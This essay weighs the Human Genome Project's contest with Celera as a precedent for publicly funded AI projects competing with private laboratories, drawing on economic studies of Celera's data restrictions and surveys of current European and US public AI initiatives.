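# What the Human Genome Project's race with Celera implies for public AI projects that compete with private laboratories

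## The genome race and today's public AI projects

The Human Genome Project was an international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003 and put the sequence online for anyone to use. Governments and charities paid for it. From 1998 it had a commercial rival, Celera Genomics, which planned to sell access to its own sequence. The public sequence stayed free, and Celera later gave up selling data. Some advocates of publicly funded AI now cite the episode as a precedent, arguing that a public project can keep a basic technology out of private control. How well the precedent applies depends on what the two sides were racing to make and what today's public AI projects are trying to make. Only a few of today's projects aim to make anything that would compete with private laboratories, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

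### What the two sides raced to produce

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, or bases, written as A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about three billion of them. Sequencing a genome means finding the order of its bases. Machines in the 1990s could read only several hundred bases at a time, far fewer than a chromosome contains. Laboratories therefore copied the DNA, broke the copies into overlapping fragments, read the fragments, and used the overlaps to work out how they fitted together.

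This is hard with human DNA because near-identical stretches appear in many places, so software can easily join two fragments that belong far apart. The Human Genome Project dealt with this by mapping large pieces of DNA to their positions before sequencing each one. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied much more on computers to reassemble it. Both first produced a draft sequence, which covers most of the genome but has gaps and errors.

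The sequence was valuable as a reference. Before it existed, a researcher looking for the gene behind an inherited disease could spend years narrowing the search to one region of a chromosome and then identifying the genes there. With the sequence, the researcher can look up the region and compare a patient's DNA against it letter by letter. Drug companies wanted the same information early and were willing to pay for it.

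The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the Human Genome Project's human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the project's data-sharing rules. The project's laboratories were in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Japan and China.

- 1990: The Human Genome Project begins.
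- February 1996: The project's leaders meet in Bermuda and adopt the Bermuda Principles, under which laboratories put new human sequence into public databases every day if they can. US rules from 1992 had allowed them six months.
- May 1998: Perkin-Elmer, a maker of scientific instruments, and the biologist Craig Venter announce the company that becomes Celera. They promise a human genome within three years.
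- June 2000: President Bill Clinton announces at the White House that both sides have a draft. Venter attends, as does Francis Collins, who leads the public project.
- February 2001: The two sides publish their drafts a day apart, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*.
- April 2003: The Human Genome Project declares the sequence complete, although researchers closed most of the remaining gaps only in 2022.
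- 2005: Celera ends its database subscriptions and gives 30 billion base pairs of human, rat and mouse data to GenBank, the free US government database.

The Bermuda meeting took place more than two years before Celera existed, so the consortium cannot have adopted daily data release in response to the company. Maxson Jones and colleagues trace the practice to nematode biologists, who shared data early to check its quality and coordinate their work. Concerns about gene patents were a further reason. The principles were also looser in practice than their reputation suggests. Funders made them formal policy only by early 1998, and Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to national data rules that conflicted with them.

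Celera's exit also needs careful interpretation. The company had by then made hundreds of millions of dollars from selling access to its data, as Agres's *Dueling Databases* reported at the time. Collins saw the exit as a sign that nobody would again build a business on subscriptions to data of this kind, but he had led the rival project.

### Weights, compute and the frontier

The product at stake in AI is a trained model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which in a large model are billions of numbers. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run and alter the model. The processing power needed to train and run a model is called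 compute, and in practice it comes from data centres full of specialised chips, or accelerators.

Private laboratories mostly keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access through apps and programming interfaces. A developer can instead publish open weights, which anyone can download and the developer can't later recall. A model with open weights isn't necessarily fully open, because its developer may withhold the training data and code.

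A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Because that level rises, a slow project can plan a frontier model but release it well behind the frontier.

### What makes an AI project public

In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) define public AI narrowly as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir define it more broadly in *Policy 101*, a primer from Harvard's Allen Lab. Their definition covers any layer of the technology that the public provides, owns and operates, whether computing infrastructure, data or models. It also includes utility-style regulation of private AI companies.

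Hardly any large project in 2026 would fully pass the strict test, and regulating AI is different from building it. A workable compromise is to call something a public AI project if governments or charities pay for most of it, it answers to the public, and it builds AI models or the resources they need.

That still leaves out some projects that are presented as national but run by private companies. Cosine, a private British start-up, is building what it bills as the country's first sovereign frontier model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the company trains the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that the British government paid for, and that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others have signed memoranda to help shape it.

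Among the projects that do qualify, or nearly do, people often confuse three kinds:

- Frontier projects train models meant to match the best that private laboratories have.
- Open-model projects train models below the frontier and publish them, usually with more attention to transparency or to neglected languages than companies give.
- Supply projects provide compute, data or access to models, and leave it to others to decide what to build.

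The Human Genome Project was the counterpart of a frontier project because it produced a human genome sequence, as Celera did, and gave it away. A supply project is closer to a programme that buys sequencing machines for universities. Such a programme may be an excellent use of money, but it would not by itself have produced a free alternative to Celera's genome.

### Frontier projects

The most ambitious plan, "CERN for AI", has not been built. It is named after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and several groups have proposed versions of it. The most detailed is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. It estimates a cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years, shared by the EU, member countries and private partners. Member countries would keep ultimate control. The think tank wants an institution that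 could eventually advance the world's most capable AI systems, but accepts that it might not do so from the start.

Supporters of a CERN for AI have not agreed on what it should be. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of such a body. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, reply that no such body exists and that the Commission has applied the label to a set of computing centres and research grants. They argue that a real CERN rests on an international treaty, takes only public money and concentrates its people in one place. The think tank's blueprint does not meet these criteria either, because it counts on private partners and proposes a body under existing EU law instead of a new treaty.

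A smaller frontier project is under way in the EU, which opened a contest called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026. The organiser, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and participating countries. It asked for a model designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The rules, set out in CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, required the model to have at least 400 billion parameters and open weights, and a private company to lead the project. The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for up to a year.

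In June, the European Commission named a group led by the Italian company Domyn as the winner (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The group includes two German Fraunhofer research institutes. It currently plans to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from late October. Domyn released a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on 20 October.

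EUROPA may not be a frontier model when it appears. The Commission describes 400 billion parameters as a scale associated with the most advanced systems, but capability also depends on the data, the amount of compute used in training, and the further training that follows the first long run. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, says that Europe has the expertise but needs more investment, and that European companies still have to be persuaded to use European systems.

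In December 2026, a group of European countries agreed to set up the newest entrant, the European Future AI Lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a public-private venture to work on frontier models, with over €1 billion in initial funding and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027.

### Open models below the frontier

Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest example of a finished public model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer, using text in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights, training code and methods. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind it, had a CHF 20 million grant from the federal university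 system and a large allotment of time on Alps. The developers presented Apertus as a model that others could inspect and build on, not as a match for the best commercial systems.

OpenEuroLLM has similar aims across a wider group of countries. It began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. It promises to publish its data, documentation, code and evaluation metrics, and to cover European languages that commercial developers may neglect. By December 2026 its researchers had a 9-billion-parameter model called Prelude and were documenting a training run for a 32-billion-parameter model. EUROPA's planned model is about fifteen times the size of the larger one.

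Current AI is harder to classify. The nonprofit launched at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 with €100 million from the French government. Its other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations and two companies, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, put total commitments at over $400 million in July, against a target of $2.5 billion over five years, and noted that the group had only just started spending. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, talks of a free public alternative to private AI, on the model of the World Wide Web, which sounds like competition with private laboratories. DeepMind's funding suggests that it, at least, does not expect to lose much business to Current AI. For now Current AI fits best with the open-model projects, though as a funder it could end up supplying data and tools instead.

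### Compute, data and access

The EU's AI gigafactories, planned as up to seven very large computing centres, are the largest of the supply projects. Under the terms in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), industry leads the consortia that build and run the centres, and the EU and national governments act as an anchor customer by buying computing time in advance. Researchers, public authorities and companies, especially small ones, would then use the machines.

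The usual figure for the gigafactories is €30 billion, of which some €20 billion is private money that the Commission hopes to attract. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, breaks down the public part. Each of four smaller sites can receive €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and each of three larger sites can receive twice as much. That comes to €5 billion, which national governments are to match, for a total of €10 billion. Only the first phase is secure. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which matches the first-phase total. The rest depends on an EU budget that starts in 2028 and that member states have yet to agree. With two thirds of the money private, the gigafactories would not strictly count as public projects, but they are included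 here because they come up so often in the debate.

Their timetable has slipped as well. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but in October the organisers moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had come in, though companies seldom file a bid of this size three weeks early. The later extensions are more significant. The deadline for the smaller sites is now 4 February 2027 because governments needed more time to commit their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the larger sites is now 30 December 2026, to give bidders longer to prepare, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported. Nokia, Telia and three other companies have nevertheless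 formed a group to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, and a Spanish consortium joins two governments with Santander, Telefónica and others. The Commission still expects to pick winners in early 2027. The sites then have up to 18 months to begin operating, so some may not open before the second half of 2028.

The main US effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and is building a platform that joins scientific datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories for research in science and energy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts $320 million in awards for the platform, mostly from the department's ordinary budget. A further $293 million is for teams that apply AI to more than 20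 national challenges (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026).

Money has been a worry there too. In April the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said that funding would help decide whether the mission kept to its timeline, FedScoop (2026) reported. In July, after several delays, the department showed the platform in public and said that about 278 teams would get access, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). At the same event the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners. Part of this is computing credit and access to the partners' own AI models, so the Genesis Mission is also a customer of the AI industry.

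An older American program, the National AI Research Resource, has the narrower purpose of giving academic researchers computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. In January 2023, a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot a year later, and companies donated much of what it offers.

### Which of them compete with private laboratories

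Few public AI projects compete with private laboratories in the sense of offering users something they could choose instead of a laboratory's model.

| Project | Money | Stage in early December 2026 | Competes with private laboratories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion proposed | Proposal | Would, if built to its full design |
| EUROPA | Computing time on EU machines | In development, release due 2027 | Yes, by intention |
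| European Future AI Lab | Over €1 billion initially | Agreed, start due spring 2027 | Probably |
| Apertus | CHF 20 million for the wider programme, plus computing time | Released 2025 | Only where a modest model will do |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million | 9-billion-parameter model, larger run | Only where a modest model will do |
| Current AI | Over $400 million committed | Began spending in 2026 | In its rhetoric; too early to tell in practice |
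| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, €20 billion private | Bidding open | No; competes with cloud providers |
| Genesis Mission | Over $600 million awarded or on offer | Platform shown, teams joining | No; uses private models |
| National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion requested | Pilot since 2024 | No |

Although the last three rows are marked "no", a start-up could train a model in a gigafactory and take customers from a private laboratory. The competitor would then be the start-up, which would not have to give its model away.

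The open-model projects face the risk Vincent and colleagues saw in 2023, that public AI will be irrelevant unless it is good, or at least competitive with private options. The researchers acknowledge that a weaker public model can still train civil servants, support research and help set standards. These benefits are real, and a hospital that needs a model it can inspect may well prefer Apertus to a stronger model that it can't. But none of these benefits puts pressure on the companies at the frontier, which the genome precedent is supposed to show a public project can do.

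Of these projects, EUROPA most resembles the Human Genome Project, because only EUROPA both aims for the frontier and must publish the result. The resemblance is only partial, since a private company leads the consortium, as the contest rules required.

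## The argument from the genome race and whether its history is right

Martin Goodson stated the precedent plainly in *An AI for humanity* (2023), a talk to the European Commission. Goodson, who runs an AI start-up and used to chair the Royal Statistical Society's data science and AI section, argued that technology companies had absorbed human knowledge without asking the people who produced it and were selling access to it. He said biologists had faced much the same threat in the 1990s, when Celera was trying to win commercial control of the human genome. In his account, the Human Genome Project stopped Celera by sequencing the genome and publishing the results every day, before the company could patent any of it. Goodson wanted governments to pay for an AI equivalent, an international project that would surpass the commercial models and share what it made.

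Goodson dismissed less ambitious plans. Britain was then setting up an institute to test companies' AI models, which he likened to reducing the Human Genome Project to checking Celera's data for errors. He also compared Celera with OpenAI, because both promised openness at first and later became closed. This fits the record on Celera, at least. The company said in 1998 that it would release its data every quarter, but according to Maxson Jones and colleagues it never did.

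Lilian Coral draws a different lesson from the same project. Her 2024 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review presents it as a model of cooperation between countries, and between governments, universities and industry. She wants an AI counterpart of the Bermuda meeting, at which governments and companies would agree on rules for releasing large language models, and she wants a public language model for civic institutions. The article mentions Celera once, as a "complementary" industry programme within the wider effort. That description is hard to reconcile with the events of May 1998, when Venter suggested that the public project leave the human genome to his company and sequence the mouse instead, and critics called openly for an end to federal funding.

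Coral's lesson could still hold despite this mistake, because it doesn't depend on Celera having threatened anyone. But it is a case for cooperation, which has little bearing on whether a public project can compete with private laboratories. Goodson's version is relevant to that question, but it depends on the history of the rivalry being right.

### The argument in steps

Goodson gave a short talk and left some of the reasoning unstated. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

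1. Private control of the human genome would have done serious harm.
2. The public project prevented that harm.
3. It did so by releasing its results openly.
4. AI resembles the genome in the respects that made open release work.
5. Governments should therefore fund a public AI project that releases its results openly.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the project would be worth its cost and wouldn't do more damage than it prevented. Goodson dismisses talk of catastrophic risk as a smokescreen, and on cost he cites nearly $1 trillion in economic impact from about $4 billion of spending on the genome. Coral has similar figures, $796 billion from $3.8 billion. These figures may show that sequencing the genome was a good idea, but not that a public project had to do it, because they include no comparison with a world in which Celera did the work alone.

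A single case is weak evidence for a general rule. People remember the Human Genome Project because it worked, and advocates who want a precedent have no reason to look for public projects that lost to private rivals. We therefore can't infer from the race how often such projects succeed. If the records are detailed enough to trace cause and effect, the race can be good evidence that such a success is possible and of how it happened. Whether it would happen again depends on whether the conditions that mattered are still present.

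Economists can compare what happened to different genes within this one episode, because Celera restricted access to some and not others, and for different lengths of time. Nobody can make such a comparison for the race as a whole. Goodson admits that "We'll never know" what the world would have looked like under Celera's control.

### Who the daily release rule was aimed at

Goodson has the order of events wrong, since the daily release rule came two years before Celera. He is partly right, though, because people already feared private control before the company existed.

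In the early 1990s an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, invited John Sulston and Robert Waterston to sequence the human genome for a private firm. The two nematode biologists later proposed the daily release rule. The Wellcome Trust stepped in to fund Sulston's human sequencing in Britain, largely, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues, because Sulston and James Watson, then head of the American genome programme, wanted to keep the sequence public.

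Patents were a separate worry, which a public agency had helped to create. In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments that its own scientists, including Venter, had sequenced. The patent office rejected the first applications in 1992 and the NIH gave up in 1994, but by then several companies were seeking similar patents. The danger was that someone could own a gene without knowing what it did, and that anyone who later found out would need the owner's permission to use it. According to Francis Collins's notes from the Bermuda meeting, the participants agreed that raw sequence with no known function wasn't a proper subject for a patent. Goodson is right, then, that the scientists wanted to keep the genome out of private hands, but they were thinking of owners other than Celera.

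Celera's arrival did change how people used the rule. In June 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on whether the new company made the federal project redundant. Collins replied that Celera had promised only quarterly release, and that nothing would hold it to that promise if its shareholders changed their minds. Maxson Jones and colleagues think this defence helped save the project but also left a false picture of the two sides as opposites, particularly on patents.

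In practice the two sides were closer on patents than that. Daily release blocked patents on genes of unknown function, but it did little to stop American patents on well-studied genes, because US law let inventors file up to a year after publication. The public project's own laboratories produced many patents on genetic material. Venter told the committee that Celera would pursue patents on a small number of well-understood genes, and he received only 15 DNA patents from human genome sequencing, most from his work at an earlier institute. In 2012 he complained that people still wrote as if the consortium had released its data every night because "the evil guy" was patenting the whole genome. Goodson came close to making that claim about him in a talk eleven years later.

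When Celera appeared, the consortium already had its daily release rule, its databases, a habit of sharing, and laboratories that had been sequencing human DNA for years. It responded to Celera by speeding up, moving the planned completion date from 2005 to 2003 and adding an early draft. The race is therefore not a precedent for a public AI project that adopts open release only after a private rival has pulled ahead. A new AI project that set out to catch up with private laboratories would have to build the capacity first, with the rivals already well ahead.

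### What Celera's restrictions cost

The best evidence that private control did harm comes from the economist Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). She studied the two years after Celera published its draft in February 2001, when the company was the only source for some genes.

Celera let anyone view the draft online or order it on a free DVD, as long as they agreed not to pass it on or use it commercially. Academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish what they found. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the database, and universities and other nonprofits between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. These terms rested on contracts and did not require Celera to hold any patents.

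Celera's conditions stopped mattering for a gene once the public project had also sequenced it. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Customers had known that it would, but they paid Celera because they didn't want to wait.

Williams identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of those known, that had been available only from Celera for some of this period. For each gene, she counted later papers on its links to a disease or other trait, and recorded whether researchers had found such a link and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used the gene. She compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project had sequenced in 2001.

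| Outcome | Celera's genes | Public genes from the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Average papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share with at least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Celera's terms explain only part of these gaps. Its genes were on average less promising from the start, because some public laboratories had first targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Williams measured promise by the number of papers published about each gene between 1970 and 2000. Once she adjusted for this and for the gene's position in the genome, the shortfall in later papers shrank from 0.88 per gene to 0.26, and the shortfall in diagnostic tests from 2.3 percentage points to 1.3.

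An adjustment like this can miss things, so she ran two further tests. One followed individual genes over time. When the public project sequenced a gene that only Celera had held, the number of papers about it rose in the first year and stayed at the higher level. The increase didn't look like a backlog of finished papers that scientists had held until the restrictions ended, because a backlog would have caused only a brief spike.

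The other test used only Celera's genes. Of these, 1,047 became free in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene didn't predict which group it fell into, so the comparison is about as close to an experiment as the episode allows. The two groups soon had similar numbers of papers each year, but the genes that became free in 2002 continued to have more known links to traits until the data end in 2009, though in some years the difference is too small to rule out chance. This pattern is what one would expect if an extra year of restriction prevented a year of research that nobody later made up.

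Williams summarizes the overall reduction in research and products as 20 to 30%, but the underlying estimates vary a good deal. With the fullest adjustments, the shortfall is about 12% for papers and 28% for genes with at least a tentative link to a trait. In the test that followed the same genes over time, the shortfall is 45% for papers and 22% for such links.

She raises a more serious caveat herself, which is that some scientists may have avoided Celera's genes and worked on free ones instead. The restricted genes would then show a loss even if the total amount of research had barely fallen. Surveys of biomedical researchers suggest that restricted access does push some of them into different projects. That can still do harm if the projects they leave are the better ones, but less harm than losing 20 to 30% of research altogether.

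The restrictions were strikingly mild. They lasted two years at most, and an academic with no commercial plans could use the draft for free. Williams thinks the terms caused the trouble. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Others hoped to turn their findings into products one day and had reason to be wary of signing anything. A company that wanted a licence usually asked for one after it had made its discovery and spent the money, which left it in a poor position to bargain. It also had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products.

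### Why gene patents seem to have mattered less

A later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), complicates the picture. It matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications with later research and commercial investment, and found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on either. Here too the genes differed from the start, but in the opposite direction, since patented genes had looked more valuable than others before anyone patented them. Two methods of separating the effect of the patent from the value of the gene gave much the same answer.

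This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a patent and a database contract restrict different things. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, so other scientists can read a patented sequence, build on it and discuss it with colleagues, and they may never hear from the patent's owner. Scientists who wanted Celera's data had to accept its conditions before seeing anything and could not pass the data on afterwards. This probably accounts for much of the difference, though that is hard to prove.

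If so, Goodson focuses on the wrong danger when he warns about Celera patenting the genome, because the harm that economists have measured came from the conditions on access. That may help his case, since private AI laboratories can also keep a model closed without patents, by withholding the weights and setting the terms on which others use it.

### What would have happened without the public project

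There is good evidence that the public project limited the harm. Research on Celera's genes increased after the public project sequenced them, and about 94% of the genes in Williams's data never came under Celera's terms. Without a free alternative, those terms would presumably have covered far more of the genome, and for longer than two years.

Applying the 20 to 30% loss to every gene would be a guess. The loss could have been larger, because a scientist who disliked Celera's terms would have had no free genes to turn to and no date when the restrictions would end. It could also have been smaller, because a company that supplied the whole field might have simplified its contracts to win more customers.

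The answer also depends on what "without the public project" means. If governments had never started in 1990, Celera might not have existed in 1998, because it used the public project's data and much of what the field had learned from the project. More realistically, Congress could have stopped paying after the 1998 hearing. Even then, Celera would probably have had competition, because the Wellcome Trust increased its funding after the company's announcement and Sulston's laboratory was one of the largest in the consortium. Losing the American money would have badly slowed the public sequence but would not necessarily have ended it.

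Some companies wanted free data as well. In 1994 the drug company Merck began a project to put gene fragments into the public databases within 48 hours, with Waterston's laboratory doing the sequencing. Merck's head of research had become concerned that broad patents on poorly understood genes would hinder drug development. Drug companies like Merck bought genetic information and did not want one supplier to own it. A permanent private monopoly was possible in 1998, but it was probably not the most likely outcome.

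Without Celera, the public project might have kept to its original date of 2005. Williams says her study doesn't judge whether Celera did more good than harm overall. If the company's arrival meant the whole genome was sequenced sooner, the benefit could outweigh the research lost on 6% of the genes. An advocate of private laboratories can therefore also cite the race, as evidence that a private challenger speeds up a slow public project.

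She also mentions that, instead of racing, the government could have paid Celera a lump sum to put its genes in the public domain. AI companies probably wouldn't sell their best models on such terms, and the price would be enormous. But the option shows a gap in the argument, because even if private control does harm, a competing public project may not be the best remedy.

### What closed AI models cost researchers

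Celera charged drug companies millions of dollars. Access to a closed AI model costs very little by comparison. Goodson describes it as "the price of an API call", meaning a request that a customer's software sends to the model. But research on Celera's genes suffered even though academics could use them for free, so low prices don't rule out similar harm from closed models. It makes more sense to ask what customers are unable to do with a closed model.

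*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that a closed model is good enough for researchers when they can check the result independently. For example, a chemist can ask one to suggest molecules and then test them in the laboratory, and it doesn't matter much how the model came up with them. A closed model is also enough to show that some AI system can do a particular thing.

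Scientists run into trouble when they want to draw conclusions about the model, for example that it is accurate at diagnosis or better than a competitor, because companies change their models, sometimes without notice, and withdraw old ones. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can now rerun the test on those versions of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has retired them. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that let users choose an exact version and guaranteed to keep it available.

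A closed product also contains more than a model. It may add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web or filter the answer, and an outsider can't tell which part made it do well or badly. A closed product also usually returns only text, while many methods need the probabilities that the model gave to different answers. A hospital might want those to judge how confident a diagnosis is. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, since the reply is also generated text. Researchers can't study a model's internal workings without the weights.

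This harm is real, but it is narrower than the harm Celera caused. It mainly affects people who study AI, including those who test whether models are safe, and has much less effect on people who use AI to study something else. Michaelov and colleagues also reason about methods rather than measure how much research has failed to happen, and that measurement is what made the genome study so useful.

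Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined more than 500,000 papers that cited AI models released by 2024 and separated those that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. Scientists went on to adapt the model in 40% of the cases where it was open and 18% of those where it was closed.

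This gap partly reflects what scientists wanted to do, since those who plan to adapt a model will choose an open one in the first place, so it doesn't prove that openness produces more research. The 78% is also less relevant to chatbots than it might seem, because most of the models in the count analyse images, and even in 2024 nearly three quarters of those adopted had fewer than a billion parameters. Use of closed models started from a low base but grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, against 24% for open ones. Much of that growth came from very large language models, the kind a public frontier project would be competing with.

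Trišović and colleagues also found that in 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists were using. Papers that used larger models tended to get more citations, so the gap may be holding science back, although better-funded teams could simply be more likely both to use larger models and to be cited. A likely reason for the gap is that big models are expensive and difficult to run. Free weights would not fix that, because a university that can't afford the hardware for a 400-billion-parameter model gains little from being allowed to download one. Free computing time might help it more.

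Repeating Williams's study of genes for AI would require models that companies first kept closed and later opened. If research on those models rose soon after the weights were released, and stayed higher than research on similar models that remained closed, the case for a comparable harm would be much stronger.

AI companies also face more competition than Celera did. For up to two years Celera was the only source for its 1,682 genes, whereas a customer who dislikes OpenAI's terms can go to Anthropic or Google, or use an open model that may be less capable. This keeps prices down and gives each company a reason to make its terms tolerable. But it doesn't help a researcher who needs a frontier model's weights if every frontier company withholds them.

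Goodson worries more about power than about lost research. He fears that the wealth from AI will go to one or two companies in Silicon Valley and that other governments will have nothing to redistribute to people who lose their jobs. That could be far more harmful than anything Celera did, but the genome race offers no evidence about it, because Celera never had that kind of power and sold a product that only laboratories and drug companies wanted. To support this part of his argument, Goodson would need evidence about the AI companies, such as how much of the profit they keep and how easily their customers can leave.

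## How giving results away can work against a private rival

Open release did not obviously hurt Celera. The company could download the public sequence, and it sold subscriptions for several years while the consortium gave its data away. But open release may have helped the public side in four ways. Publication can prevent later patents. A free product limits what a competitor can charge for a similar one. Frequent release lets laboratories catch each other's mistakes and see who has fallen behind. A promise to give everything away can persuade a government to keep funding the project. These effects depend on different conditions, so an AI project might get some of them without the others.

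### What the Bermuda Principles required

John Sulston wrote the first draft of the rules on a whiteboard in the last session of the 1996 meeting. Laboratories were to post every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases on their own websites, preferably each day, and to send finished sequence to the public databases at once. The rules for rough and finished data were separate, so a laboratory could share rough data without vouching for it. The Sanger Centre, Sulston's laboratory in Britain, labelled its unfinished sequence as subject to error and told people to use it at their own risk. A year later the participants raised the threshold to 2,000 bases and agreed that finished sequence should have no more than one error in 10,000.

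According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, people endorsed the rules personally in a show of hands, since many had no power to commit the agencies that paid them. Francis Collins wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place in his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Funders enforced the rules through grants. The Wellcome Trust made them a condition of its human sequencing money in 1996. Collins's institute at the NIH, the NHGRI, at first asked only for release "as rapidly as possible", then set a 24-hour limit in April 1997, according to its policy statement (NHGRI, 2003).

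Governments that wanted to stay in the project came under pressure too. Germany's research ministry had planned to let its scientists keep data confidential for up to six months and then give a group of German companies three months' privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and his counterpart at the US Department of Energy wrote that a country with such a policy was not participating in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, one of the ministry's grantees, threatened to turn down nearly 20 million Deutschmarks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories.

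Some centres still fell short of the rule. In 1997 technical problems meant that they released data only once a quarter, and similar difficulties continued into 1998. Celera would soon promise quarterly release too, and Collins would tell Congress that this was not good enough.

### Blocking patents

An invention must be new and not obvious to be patented, and earlier publications, or prior art, count against a claim on both points. Posting raw sequence overnight therefore made it very hard for anyone else to patent that sequence as such. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, adds that publication can also make later discoveries too obvious to patent, so a laboratory that is losing a race can publish to limit what the winner can own. She thinks this may be why the laggards in DNA sequencing so often praised the public domain. Her examples include Merck's free database of gene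 fragments, which came after at least two companies had built private ones. She doubts, though, that Merck's database would stop those companies from patenting the full genes.

Publication blocks patents no matter who publishes. In June 1998 Venter told Congress that his company's plan to release its data would make the human genome "unpatentable", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998). If Celera had kept its promise to release the data, that release would have had much the same effect on patents as the consortium's, a few months later.

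The NIH also had limited power over the laboratories it funded, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allows American universities and other grantees to patent what they invent with federal money. The NIH could have sought an exemption but never did. Instead, it told grantees that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would watch for attempts to patent it. Collins told the hearing that early deposit seemed to have stopped the genome centres from filing for patents, because they were too busy producing data. Maxson Jones and colleagues agree that the centres appear not to have sought patents on raw sequence.

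Patents on well-understood genes remained possible. In *The Common Thread*, his memoir of the project, Sulston (2002) accepts that the public draft made the sequence itself unpatentable, but not its possible future uses. Eisenberg noted in 2000 that the US government reportedly held more patents on DNA sequences than any company.

Early publication could even help a rival get a patent. Eisenberg imagines a university and a company that have each sequenced a different part of the same gene. If the university publishes its part, the company can combine it with its own data and apply for a patent on the whole gene.

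The SNP Consortium, a group of drug companies and other funders, took this risk seriously. It was mapping places where one person's DNA differs from another's by a single letter, and wanted to keep them free for everyone. It filed patent applications on its discoveries, waited to publish them until it had mapped them, and then gave up its right to the patents. Under a procedure in US law at the time, the discoveries counted as prior art from the day of filing, even while they were unpublished. This was probably a better way to stop patents than daily release, but researchers had to wait longer for the data. The Human Genome Project chose daily release, which suggests that preventing patents was not its only concern, or even its main one.

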